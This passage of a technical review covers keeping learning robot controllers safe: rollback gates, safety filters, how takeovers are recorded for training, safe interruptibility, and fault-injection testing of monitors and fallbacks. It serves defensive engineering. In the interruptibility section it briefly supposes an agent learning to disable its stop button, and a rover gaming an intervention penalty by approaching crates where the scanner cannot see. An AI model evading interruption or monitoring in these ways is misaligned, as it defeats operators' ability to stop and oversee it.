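The rollback arrangement admitted every candidate and restored the previous version if reward in service fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. Each of the four runs had three damaged versions. The rule caught all three in the first three runs and none in the fourth, where the drops were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%. It had no false triggers. Because the rule works when damage is well above its limit but not when it is below, catching nine of the twelve damaged versions does not establish a general detection rate of 75%. The rule never triggered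 with weaker noise, which reduced the policies' reward by an average of 12.7% in one run.

Rollback did not noticeably speed up recovery in this experiment. Reward returned to normal after about one round with either the rollback rule or no protection, except in one unprotected case that did not recover in the time measured. This is possibly because each policy already had a simple rule for discarding worse versions. Random noise may also be easier to train away than a mistake the agent has learned from its data. The gate had a clearer benefit because it kept the damaged versions from entering service. Without it, they reduced reward by an average of 14.5% when they arrived, and on a real robot some of that loss could be broken equipment.

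### Slow drift

A rule that compares each version with recent ones can miss a steady decline. For example, a rule might trigger when performance is at least 15% below the median of the previous three rounds. If performance falls by 7% every round, that median is the value from two rounds earlier. The current value is always about 13.5% below it (0.93² ≈ 0.865), so the rule never triggers.

| Round | Performance | Drop from the median of the previous three | Drop from the original |
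|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 13.5% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 13.5% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 48.4% | 13.5% | 51.6% |

After ten rounds the agent has lost more than half of its performance without triggering a rollback. Any steady loss of less than about 7.8% per round also fails to trigger one. The gate does not prevent this decline, because it compares each candidate with the current incumbent and allows a 10% loss every time.

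If the rule compares every version with a fixed baseline, the version that passed the original release tests, it detects the decline in round 3. Engineers should then restore that original version, because the version from round 2 has already lost 13.5%.

A fixed baseline can become outdated because the machine and its tasks also change. If worn wheels slow every policy down, the rule will trigger even though no update was bad. Rerunning the baseline version on the same day can distinguish this from a bad update. If the baseline still performs well, the updates caused the decline. If it has become just as slow, the cause is probably the machine or the task, and a rollback will not help.

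### One lost task in a healthy average

Average performance can also hide the complete loss of one skill. If an agent does seven tasks equally well and forgets one, its average falls by a seventh, or 14.3%, which is again just under the 15% limit. Qin and colleagues injected random noise that affects all the weights at once, so their experiment provides little evidence about this kind of failure.

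Yardımcı and Çoğurcu studied it directly. They continued to train a small vision-language-action model on seven simulated manipulation tasks at once, for 200 iterations. A task counted as collapsed if its success rate over the last five tests was below half of its starting value. They compared three ways of setting the exploration noise, with three runs each:

- With a fixed noise level, two of the three runs lost tasks, one run losing four and the other one.
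- With a noise level that the agent learned for itself, all three runs lost between four and six tasks.
- With a controller that adjusted the noise to the situation, no run lost a task.

The controller uses the least noise (0.12) when the situation is familiar and the agent predicts it will do well, and the most (0.42) when the situation is new and the agent predicts it will do poorly. The average noise level was close to the fixed level of 0.25, so the benefit did not come simply from exploring less.

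This evidence is promising but limited. With three runs per method, all the runs of one method would beat all the runs of another by chance one time in ten, even if the two were equally good. The extra training did not raise the overall success rate above its starting value under any method, even for agents that kept their skills. On eight other simulated tasks, the controller brought no clear benefit and did worse on two of them.

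Yardımcı and Çoğurcu also explain why a collapsed task may need a rollback. While the agent still occasionally succeeds, it receives some reward and can improve again. If it stops succeeding entirely, it may never receive that reward, and more training on the same task will not help.

Checking each task separately requires a suitable alarm limit. Suppose an agent normally succeeds 65% of the time on each of seven tasks and gets 30 test attempts at each. If an alarm goes off when the success rate on any task falls 15% below normal, chance alone would cause at least one false alarm in about 60% of test rounds. A limit at half the normal rate would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would miss smaller losses. Even scores for the whole agent are noisy. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tested the same weights four times, with 210 attempts each time, and measured success rates from 54.8% to 62.9%, so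 the lowest score was 13% below the highest.

### Verified updates on a real robot

Robo-COP uses a staged release on a real robot arm. A language model decides whether the recorded experience justifies training. If training produces a candidate, the robot tries it first on the relevant skills and falls back on the current version or on scripted movements when it fails. These rescues can make a poor candidate look successful, so the system also reviews which skills the candidate completed by itself. It adopts the candidate only if those skills meet expectations, overall success has not fallen by more than a set margin, and skills from earlier updates have not got worse. The system can reject a candidate before the trial period ends but must wait until then to adopt one.

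Zhang and colleagues tested this on three physical tasks, each with 50 practice attempts and 20 held-out tests. The table shows success in the tests.

| Task | Robo-COP's decision | Frozen policy | Robo-COP | Forced update without verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | Trained, then rejected the update | 40% | 40% | Not tested |
| Lidded pot | Trained and adopted the update | 35% | 70% | Not tested |
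| Mustard and carrots | Did not train | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The adopted update doubled the number of successes from 7 to 14 out of 20. With so few tests, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 percentage points. After the forced update, successes fell from 8 to 4 out of 20. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirming that waiting was right, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The true change could be anywhere from a loss of 44 points to a gain of 8. Several training runs per task would show whether these outcomes are typical.

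The trial period on the real robot was also short, at 10 attempts. Suppose the system normally succeeds 40% of the time and must reach at least 30% during the trial, the same margin as in simulation. An update that cuts the true rate to 20% would still pass about a third of the time, compared with about one time in nine over the 25 attempts used in simulation. The review of individual skills adds protection, but it relies on another language model's judgement.

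Across ten simulated tasks, average success in the held-out tests was 73.8% for Robo-COP, 64.8% for the frozen system and 65.8% for a system that installed a new policy every 30 attempts without checking it. Robo-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidates, but verification did not ensure that the updates it adopted were improvements. It ended with an updated policy on six tasks, and on three of them it scored 6, 14 and 18 points below the frozen system. The average gain on the six was 11.3 points, but most of it came from the block-sorting task on which the frozen system had fallen to 6%. Without that task, the average gain was 2.8 points.

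### Restricting updates in advance

Instead of testing each update after training, engineers can limit how far the weights may move. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, do this for an agent that already performs one task safely and has to learn another. Their method has three steps:

1. List every state of the original task in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions in that state.
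2. Find a range around each weight such that, for any combination of weights within these ranges, the policy's preferred action is safe in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

If a weight starts at 0.80 and may move by at most 0.05, an update to 0.91 is reduced to 0.85. A computer cannot test every combination of weights, so it passes ranges of weights through the network and calculates the worst case. It checks that the combined probability of the safe actions is above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With four possible moves, three of them safe, the threshold is 75%. If the combined probability of the safe moves exceeds that, at least one of them has a probability above 25% and the unsafe move has a probability below 25%, so the most probable move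 is safe.

Anisimov and colleagues prove that every version produced in this way remains safe on the original task. They tested the method in small grid worlds, with ten runs each. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and then learns a new arrangement of the holes. The agents learned the new lake under every method. On the original lake, the agent trained with SafeAdapt avoided the holes in every episode, while one trained without restrictions avoided them in 10% of episodes. An agent trained with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task, avoided them in 60%.

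The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The states and actions must be finite in number, every listed state must have a safe action, and the original policy must be safe with some margin. The agent must also always take its preferred action, which rules out random exploration. The guarantee does not cover hazards that the new task introduces, and the permitted ranges may contain no policy that performs the new task well.

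A physical robot makes these conditions hard to meet. If engineers divided the rover's position into 100 by 100 squares, with 36 directions and 20 speeds, they would have 7.2 million states to check. Listing every possible camera image would be impractical. SafeAdapt labels an action unsafe if it can lead to an unsafe state in the next step. This definition misses actions that leave the rover unable to stop before a crate but don't cause a collision within one step. Shortly before the collision, no safe action is left. Engineers would instead have to label as unsafe every action that takes the rover out of the recoverable region, and check the labels again whenever the brakes wear.

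SafeAdapt also doesn't protect the agent's performance on its original task, only its safety. In the other grid world, where the agent collects apples, its reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, although it never chose a poisoned apple. An agent restricted in this way would still need a watch period and a checkpoint to return to.

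## How interventions change what the agent learns

Rollback deals with harmful learning after it has happened. Takeovers can cause some of that learning, and what the agent learns from a takeover depends largely on which action the software records.

### One overridden action

The rover is approaching a crate, and its policy outputs a full-speed command. The monitor rejects the command, the fallback controller brakes, and the rover stops a metre later without touching the crate. If the rover earns one point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, it has earned one point for that metre. The software can record this event in several ways.

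| What the software records | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| The proposed action (full speed) and 1 point | Full speed towards a crate is as good as braking |
| The executed action (braking) and 1 point | Braking works here, but nothing about full speed |
| The proposed action and 1 point minus a penalty of 5 | Full speed towards a crate is worse than braking |
| The proposed action and its simulated result, a collision | Full speed towards a crate costs about 100 points |
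| Nothing | Nothing, although takeovers happen where the agent most needs to improve |

Recording the agent's proposal of full speed with 1 point is accurate while the monitor works, because the proposal does end in a safe stop. But an agent that trains on such records has no reason to brake by itself.

Recording the executed action causes a different problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from actions that the current policy chose. If the policy brakes near a crate 2% of the time but the records show it braking every time, the algorithm calculates its updates as if the policy had chosen to brake every time. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore recommends recording the proposed action for on-policy algorithms. Off-policy algorithms can learn from another controller's actions, so they can use either the proposed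 or the executed action.

A penalty can also grow with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by subtracting α‖a_proposed − a_executed‖² from the reward, where α sets the penalty's strength. If a filter reduces the rover's acceleration from 2 to 1.8 metres per second squared, the penalty is 0.04α. If it changes full acceleration to full braking, from 2 to −2, the penalty is 16α, which is 400 times as large.

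### Two early comparisons

Phan and colleagues used a simulated inverted pendulum to compare two ways of training policies when a fallback overrides their unrecoverable actions. Some policies trained on the recoverable actions that the fallback substituted for their own. The others trained on the unrecoverable actions they had proposed, each recorded with a penalty, but not on the actions the fallback then took to end the attempt safely. After a million training steps, each policy controlled the pendulum from the same 1,000 starting states, and each run ended at the first unrecoverable action.

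The policies trained on substituted actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps, while the penalised policies never proposed one. The result was the same for an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm, and random recoverable substitutes worked no better than the fallback's. The penalised policies also started a new attempt after each mistake, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it is hard to explain such a large difference by the restarts alone.

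The 2022 ablation by Hamilton and colleagues was much larger. They trained 880 agents in 88 set-ups, with ten random seeds each, to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. They then tested every agent with the safety filter on and off. The table shows how often agents trained with PPO docked successfully, for the type of filter that simulates the fallback forward.

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
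|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty worked well in three dimensions, but in two dimensions it only narrowed the gap. Within a single set-up, agents trained with some random seeds came to depend on the filter, while others did not. Hamilton and colleagues did not test whether a larger penalty would have helped.

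Success rates can also fail to show that an agent depends on its filter. In tests of a filter that used a region computed in advance, unpenalised agents docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But without it, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Penalised agents broke one in about 1 of 703 steps, and took three times as long because they had learned to fly within the limits.

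PPO agents trained on executed actions with the same filter never docked in two dimensions, whether the filter was on or off. Agents trained on executed actions with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, did learn to balance the pendulum without help. This SAC result conflicts with the off-policy result of Phan and colleagues. The two studies used different algorithms and rewards, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

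In the ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues, agents trained without a filter and penalized for actual violations were consistently among the best. That result is useful for training in simulators, but few operators would let a real spacecraft learn by exceeding its speed limits. Where training itself must be safe, the researchers recommend a filter with a penalty.

### Retraining during a takeover

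Phan and colleagues also used takeovers as training time. While the fallback drives, the agent runs in shadow mode and the software repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, with some random noise added for exploration.
2. A model of the plant simulates the result of that action one step ahead.
3. The software records the proposed action with the simulated result, and with a large penalty if the action would have triggered a takeover.
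4. The learning algorithm updates the agent's weights.

The agent learns from its own mistakes without those mistakes affecting the physical system. Its weights stay fixed while it controls the system. The software replaces the agent's original training data gradually rather than all at once, which made the updates more stable.

On the simulated rover, the takeovers provided time for about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the old and new policies without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions. Runs with an action that would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because they included less time in states where the agent had trouble. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so these figures do not show how well the retrained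 rover would cope in a different room.

Retraining in this way requires a model that is accurate at least one step ahead. If the model treats a slippery floor as dry, the agent can receive a good reward for an action that would cause a collision.

### When dependence matters

An agent depends on a filter if it performs well, or behaves safely, only while the filter is on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that this dependence is not a problem if the filter stays on after training. Their argument is reasonable for performance but less so for safety, because filters and monitors sometimes fail.

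In the earlier example with independent failures, a monitor that missed 1% of errors let one past every 100,000 hours. Suppose that a dependent agent uses the same monitor as its ordinary brake, ten times an hour, instead of as a backup. The monitor would then let an error past every ten hours.

Dependence on the filter also matters when engineers change the filter or install the policy on a machine with a different one. They can test for it by running the agent in simulation with the filter off. On the real machine, they can count interventions per hour, which is safer than switching the filter off.

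Conversely, a policy trained without a filter may repeatedly command actions that a later-added filter must correct, making its commands oscillate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, with both kinds of policy. With a filter on, the policy trained with one flew more smoothly and accurately than the policy trained without one, which tracked its path poorly.

### A proof that filters need not limit performance

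Engineers often assume that a filter limits how well an agent can learn to perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not be so. Let φ(s, a) be the action that reaches the plant when the agent proposes a in state s, and let Ω be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the plant safe forever. A perfect filter has two properties in every state in Ω:

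- φ(s, a) always keeps the plant in Ω.
- If a already keeps the plant in Ω, then φ(s, a) = a.

The agent trains on the actions it proposes and on the rewards and states that follow from the actions actually executed. By the theorem, if a policy's expected reward is within ε of the highest possible with the filter in place, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never violates safety.

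The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so a perfect filter never changes them and the policy gets the same reward with or without the filter. No other policy can get more reward behind the filter, because the filter lets only safe actions reach the plant.

The proof requires several conditions:

- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time.
- Every training run starts in Ω.
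- The physics and the reward function stay the same, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind.
- The same filter stays on after training.

Oh et al. tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs per method. One filter simulated the fallback until the car had stopped. It prevented all violations during training, and the agents' final rewards matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

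This is compatible with the drop from 92% to 34% in the ablation, because the theorem applies to performance with the filter on and the drop appeared with it off. Under the theorem, a rover could propose full speed at every crate and still count as optimal. The theorem also does not limit how long training takes. The unpenalised agents that docked only half the time in three dimensions, even with the filter on, may therefore have needed more training or a better filter.

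A perfect filter is hard to build for a real machine. One that allows for worn brakes and sensor errors has to intervene early, so it also blocks some actions that would have been safe. If the best route requires one of those actions, the agent cannot learn it. The agent may also need to adapt to the kind of physical change that the theorem excludes.

A penalty for interventions need not reduce the best achievable performance. If the filter is perfect, the agent could propose the corrected action itself and get the same result without the penalty. But near the safety boundary, exploration noise can trigger the penalty even when the intended action is safe, so with a large penalty the agent may learn to stay farther from the boundary than necessary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the size of the penalty affects what the agent learns, and that there is no guarantee that all its proposals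 will end up safe.

### Leaving recovery steps out of the update

When a robot stumbles, a recovery policy may control it for many steps, so much of the data can come from a controller that is not learning. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects the learning algorithm for this. It uses a fixed recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region around its normal upright posture.

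An on-policy update adds up a term for each step t of a run,

∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × R,

where R is the discounted reward of the whole run and ∇ log π gives the change in weights that would make the action more likely. If the recovery controller chose some of the actions, their terms change the agent's weights on account of choices it did not make. SafeExplorer leaves these terms out but keeps the recovery period in R. In a run of 100 steps with 20 under the recovery controller, the sum has 80 terms, and R still includes the cost of a fall during recovery.

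Daneshmand and colleagues prove that, on average, this gives the correct gradient for the agent and the recovery controller working together. The omitted terms do not belong in that gradient because the recovery controller's choices do not depend on the agent's weights. A more common correction, importance sampling, divides the agent's probability of each action by the recovery controller's. This fails if the recovery controller always gives the same command in the same state, because there is then no probability density to divide by.

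Without the recovery steps, the agent also does not learn how to act outside the region. SafeExplorer therefore trains it to imitate the recovery controller's actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

In simulation, SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than PPO on three walking robots, with equal or higher final rewards. These ratios overstate the benefit of the gradient correction because PPO had no recovery controller. A better test is on the four-legged Ant, where SafeExplorer reached the target reward with all ten random seeds even though the recovery controller failed in 8.7% of interventions. A version that kept the recovery steps in the update reached it with two.

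All tests were in simulation, and each robot trained for 8 or 16 million steps. At 50 steps per second, even 8 million would take a real robot 44 hours of continuous walking. The headline ratios are for a recovery controller that already exists, so they exclude any falls needed to train it. The proof covers takeovers triggered by the plant's state, so it does not apply to a Simplex monitor that reacts to a proposed action.

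### Separate memories for the agent and the fallback

Takeovers are rare once an agent is fairly good, so an algorithm that samples its stored experience at random will rarely train on them. If 1,000 of 100,000 records come from takeovers, a batch of 256 contains only two or three on average. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes CogRun, which is designed for robots that learn outdoors without a network connection. CogRun keeps the agent's records and the fallback's in separate replay buffers and draws part of every batch from each.

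CogRun's fallback takes over when the robot comes too close to an obstacle or its body is too high or too low. CogRun stores the actions the fallback executes, which the pendulum experiments suggest can be a mistake, but it also subtracts reward for every step the fallback is in control. The agent's last action before the takeover reaches the robot, so the agent can learn that this action led to a penalty. As the robot approaches the takeover limits, CogRun also mixes the agent's command with actions that the fallback took in similar situations.

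Cai and colleagues tested CogRun on a real four-legged robot that learned to walk along a forest path of stones and packed dirt. The robot completed 19 of 20 consecutive trips without a fall or collision. The remaining trip ended on terrain that the robot could enter but not cross safely. Two earlier frameworks with fallbacks, Real-DRL and model predictive shielding, each completed 10 of 20 trips, with nine and ten falls or collisions respectively.

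This is an impressive result for a robot learning outdoors. But the robot was learning from one trip to the next, so an early bad update could have spoiled many later trips. That makes the difference between 19 and 10 weaker evidence than it would be for 20 separate training runs. It is also unclear how much the separate buffers contributed, because the only ablation, on a simulated off-road vehicle, removed the method for choosing relevant memories and the mixing of actions but kept the buffers.

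### Blending instead of switching

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the learning problem to the switch from the agent's action to the fallback's. When the fallback replaces the agent's action completely, a small change in the agent's weights has no effect on what the plant does, so the algorithm has little information about how to change them. Different unsafe proposals also lead to the same executed action, so the agent cannot tell a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one.

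Their system, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers' commands:

a = (1 − λ) × a_agent + λ × a_fallback.

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (e^{p(1 − m)} − 1) / (e^p − 1).

With p = 2, the fallback has 27% of the weight when half the margin is left, and 62% when a fifth is left. With p = 6, these figures are 5% and 30%. At the boundary the fallback has full control, as in a Simplex takeover. Until then, the agent's choices affect the plant, so the agent can learn from them. The agent's exploration noise also shrinks as the fallback's weight, λ, rises.

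The table compares AutoSafe with a Simplex-style switch on four simulated tasks, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Reward with switch | Reward with AutoSafe | Violations with switch | Violations with AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulate blood glucose | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fly a quadcopter to a target | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50.0 | 0 |
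| Walk a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

AutoSafe did much better than the switch on the quadcopter. On the four-legged robot, the rewards varied so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance. The switch did slightly better at glucose control. In another test, Cao and colleagues gave the cart a target 10 or 20 centimetres from where the fallback returned it. The frequency of takeovers stopped falling after about 20,000 steps with the switch, while the agent relied on the fallback less and less with blending.

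AutoSafe was also trained on a real cart and pole in three runs. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, controlled the cart 50 times a second, while a workstation updated the policy. The agent improved while staying safe, and the fallback's share of control fell. This is encouraging, but a laboratory cart is much easier to control than a quadcopter.

With blending, the two controllers' commands can still cancel each other out. The intervention rule is also not fully independent of the agent, because AutoSafe learns part of the rule, p, together with the policy to increase reward. In the tests with a shifted target, p rose as the target moved farther from the fallback's target, which delayed the intervention. The takeover at the boundary should therefore run in a separate monitor that training cannot change.

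### Interruptions that should not change the agent's goal

The methods above treat a takeover as a sign of danger, but people also interrupt machines for other reasons. Staff might turn the rover away from a loading bay because a lorry is due. If the rover learns to avoid the bay even when no lorry is coming, the interruptions have biased its learning. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), along with the risk that an agent might learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling its stop button.

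They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. After a reward r and a move to state s′, they adjust this estimate towards different targets:

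- Q-learning uses r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), the value of the best next action b.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action a′ that the agent actually carries out.

Suppose the rover can take a long corridor worth 6 points or enter the loading bay. From the bay, driving on is worth 10 points and turning back is worth nothing. Staff make the rover turn back on half of its visits. Without discounting, Sarsa's estimate of the bay's value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so the rover learns to take the corridor. Q-learning's estimate is 10 because it uses the value of the best next action, which is still to drive on, so the rover continues to choose the bay.

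For this to work, the software must record turning back as the rover's own action. If it records "drive on" with no points whenever staff intervene, driving on appears to be worth only 5 points, and Q-learning avoids the bay too. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as part of its environment. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but standard Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one.

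The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, which the agent can observe fully and try repeatedly. Whether an interruption occurs may depend only on the current state. The agent must also ignore some interruptions, with a probability that falls slowly towards zero, so that it can keep exploring. Under one schedule that the theorem allows, the agent ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. If people tried to interrupt it on each of 10,000 visits, it would ignore them about 200 times. That may be acceptable in a loading bay, but not when a monitor is braking to avoid hitting a person.

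The property is also the wrong goal for safety takeovers, because the agent should learn to avoid the danger that triggered them. Penalising takeovers can teach this, but it rewards the agent for avoiding takeovers rather than danger. A rover that loses points whenever its scanner triggers the brakes might learn to approach crates from an angle the scanner does not cover. Engineers should therefore record the reason for each intervention and penalise only those caused by danger. If takeovers become less frequent, they should use a sensor that plays no part in the penalty to check whether danger has fallen too.

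## Testing the monitor, the fallback and the restore path

As a learning agent gets better at avoiding danger, its monitor takes over less often, so ordinary driving provides less evidence that the monitor and the fallback controller work. Suppose the rover's agent needs a takeover once every 200 hours. Engineers who watch it for 1,000 hours will see about five takeovers, and even if all five succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%. If the engineers staged takeovers instead, at two minutes each, they could run 300 in ten hours.

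Testing the monitor on a competent agent measures needless takeovers well, because any intervention during most of the agent's driving is a mistake. A monitor that never lets the rover move would pass every collision test, so the tests have to count both needless takeovers and missed dangers. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) considers a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the motors and opens a parachute. It assigns a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted region and α for opening the parachute. With α = 0.05, a monitor that let the drone leave twice and opened the parachute 10 times would have a total penalty of 2.5, while one that let it leave once and opened the parachute 40 times would have a total of 3.

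### A test plan for the rover

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. The plan below combines it with staged takeovers and a practice restore.

| Test | What the engineers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst agent | Replace the policy with a program that gives the most dangerous commands the interface accepts | The rover never touches a crate |
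| Sensor faults | Freeze, shift or delay the scanner's readings | The monitor detects the fault or still brakes in time |
| Timing faults | Run a program that uses up processor time or keeps a port locked | Commands arrive on time, or the watchdog restarts the computer |
| Software faults | Freeze the operating system or stop the monitor | The rover stops without the agent's help |
| Takeover at the edge | Trigger a takeover at the last recoverable distance | The rover stops just short of the crate |
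| Restore drill | Load a checkpoint onto an empty computer | The policy gives the commands on record |

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting response time, false alarms, safety margins, task success and recovery success. A "passed" result alone doesn't show how close the rover came to the crate. If that margin shrinks from 20 centimetres to 5 over several months of recorded tests, engineers can look for the cause before a test fails.

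### The worst commands an agent can give

A Simplex guarantee is supposed to hold for any agent, so an agent designed to choose dangerous commands tests it better than a good one. When the rover faces a crate, the worst command is full acceleration. In other positions, a program can simulate each available command and choose the one that leaves the smallest margin. Checking one command at a time can miss dangers that take longer to develop, such as gaining speed in an open area before turning towards a crate, so the test agent should also try sequences of commands.

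The test agent should also misbehave in less dramatic ways. It can alternate between full speed and full braking every cycle, stay just inside the takeover boundary, stop sending commands, or send a value that is not a number. If one of these defeats the monitor, the guarantee is false even if the real agent would never have done the same thing, and nobody knows what the real agent will do after its next update.

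A foam block can stand in for the crate. Engineers can also add a virtual crate to the scanner data, which makes a failed stop harmless. But a virtual crate doesn't test whether the scanner detects a real object, so some tests need the foam block.

### Injecting faults

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested filters on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. To imitate bad sensors, they changed the distances just before each filter used them, without changing the simulated robot or obstacles, so they could compare the filter's input with the true distances. They also added obstacles to make the task harder. The table shows how many time steps the robot spent in collision with each of four filters.

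| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

The three filters performed similarly in the easiest setting but very differently in the harder ones. Random errors in the distance readings made the potential-field filter much worse, but it had the fewest collisions when readings were delayed. Ghosh and colleagues call their sensor-fault results preliminary, and the crowding results also look noisy. The sliding-mode filter collided less often when there were 30 obstacles than when there were 15, probably because of where the obstacles happened to be.

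Random noise is a fairly easy test. If each scan has an independent error of about 10 centimetres, averaging ten scans reduces the error to about 3 centimetres. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, so the test plan should also include constant errors in the dangerous direction. When the agent and the monitor share a sensor, engineers should corrupt the data at the sensor. If they corrupt only the agent's copy, the monitor still receives correct data, and the test can't show whether the monitor would catch a fault that affects both.

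To test timing faults, Jagtap and colleagues locked the serial port in randomly chosen cycles. Random timing is useful because a fault that always occurs at the same point in a cycle tests only that point. They also measured the restart time from outside the computer, which cannot reliably time its own recovery while frozen. The signal they used came from an output pin that the fallback controller switched on as soon as it ran. For the rover, an external camera can measure how long the brakes take to act after a foam block appears.

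Faults can also coincide. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tested a learned F-16 controller and its filter with four difficulties at once: an inaccurate aerodynamic model, limits on how fast the actuators could move, noisy measurements and sudden changes of target. They report that the system still met its airspeed requirement. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten faults have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, even before varying their size or timing.

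### Taking over at the last moment

With a 0.3-second delay, the rover needs 2.38 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A test that triggers the takeover at 4 metres will pass even if the brakes have lost almost half their strength, so it can keep passing for months while they wear out. A test at the calculated boundary checks the delay, the brakes and the formula together. The boundary changes with speed and is 1.03 metres at 1 metre per second, so the test should cover several speeds.

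Jagtap and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation. Their helicopter's recoverable region was a many-sided shape defined by 106 inequalities. They started the fallback controller from every corner of the shape and checked that the helicopter was back inside the region one control cycle later, and also after the extra time a restart would take.

If the model is linear, engineers can test only the corners of the region. Any state inside is a weighted average of the corner states, and applying the same weights to the corners' safe commands gives a command that is safe for that state. Most plants are not linear, so engineers also have to test states along the edges and in the interior.

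### Restore drills

Restoring a checkpoint is easy to assume and easy to get wrong. A drill needs a record to compare with, so engineers should save some raw sensor readings with each checkpoint, along with the command that the policy gave for each reading. The drill then has five steps:

1. Load the checkpoint onto a spare computer with empty storage.
2. Replay the raw readings with exploration switched off, and compare the commands with the record.
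3. Run one training update on a fixed batch of data, and compare the resulting weights with recorded ones.
4. Drive the rover round a short course at low speed, to check that the policy still suits its brakes and wheels.
5. Write down how long the restore took.

The replay would catch the normalisation error that made Sunday's policy brake too late, because every command would be calculated from a wrongly scaled distance. It would miss the error if the recorded readings were already normalised. The training update catches a missing optimiser state, which does not affect a policy that is driving without learning. Different processors round numbers differently, so the comparison needs a small tolerance, such as a hundredth of a metre per second.

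Engineers should also cut the power halfway through some restores. The computer should then either finish the restore after rebooting or keep a complete earlier version. Twenty successful restores in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%. None of the works that Ding and colleagues surveyed reports how often recovery succeeded, so a team will probably have to collect its own figures.

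### Falsification: searching for the smallest margin

A simulator can run many more tests than engineers can stage, but random testing mostly covers situations that are obviously safe. Falsification searches directly for a violation. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as finding parameters and inputs for which the simulated system breaks a stated requirement.

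A common method turns the requirement into a number that is positive when the system meets it and negative when the system breaks it. Suppose the rover must always stay at least 0.2 metres from a crate. If d(t) is its distance at time t, the margin for a run is

ρ(p, i) = the smallest value of d(t) − 0.2 during the run.

The search then looks for the p and i that minimise ρ, and stops when ρ is negative. One run might have a margin of 0.9 metres. A longer scanner delay reduces it to 0.3, and a slippery floor then reduces it to −0.05, which is a violation. A search that recorded only passes and failures would have scored the first two runs the same, leaving no basis for continuing from the second. Annpureddy and colleagues published S-TaLiRo, a well-known tool for this kind of search, in 2011.

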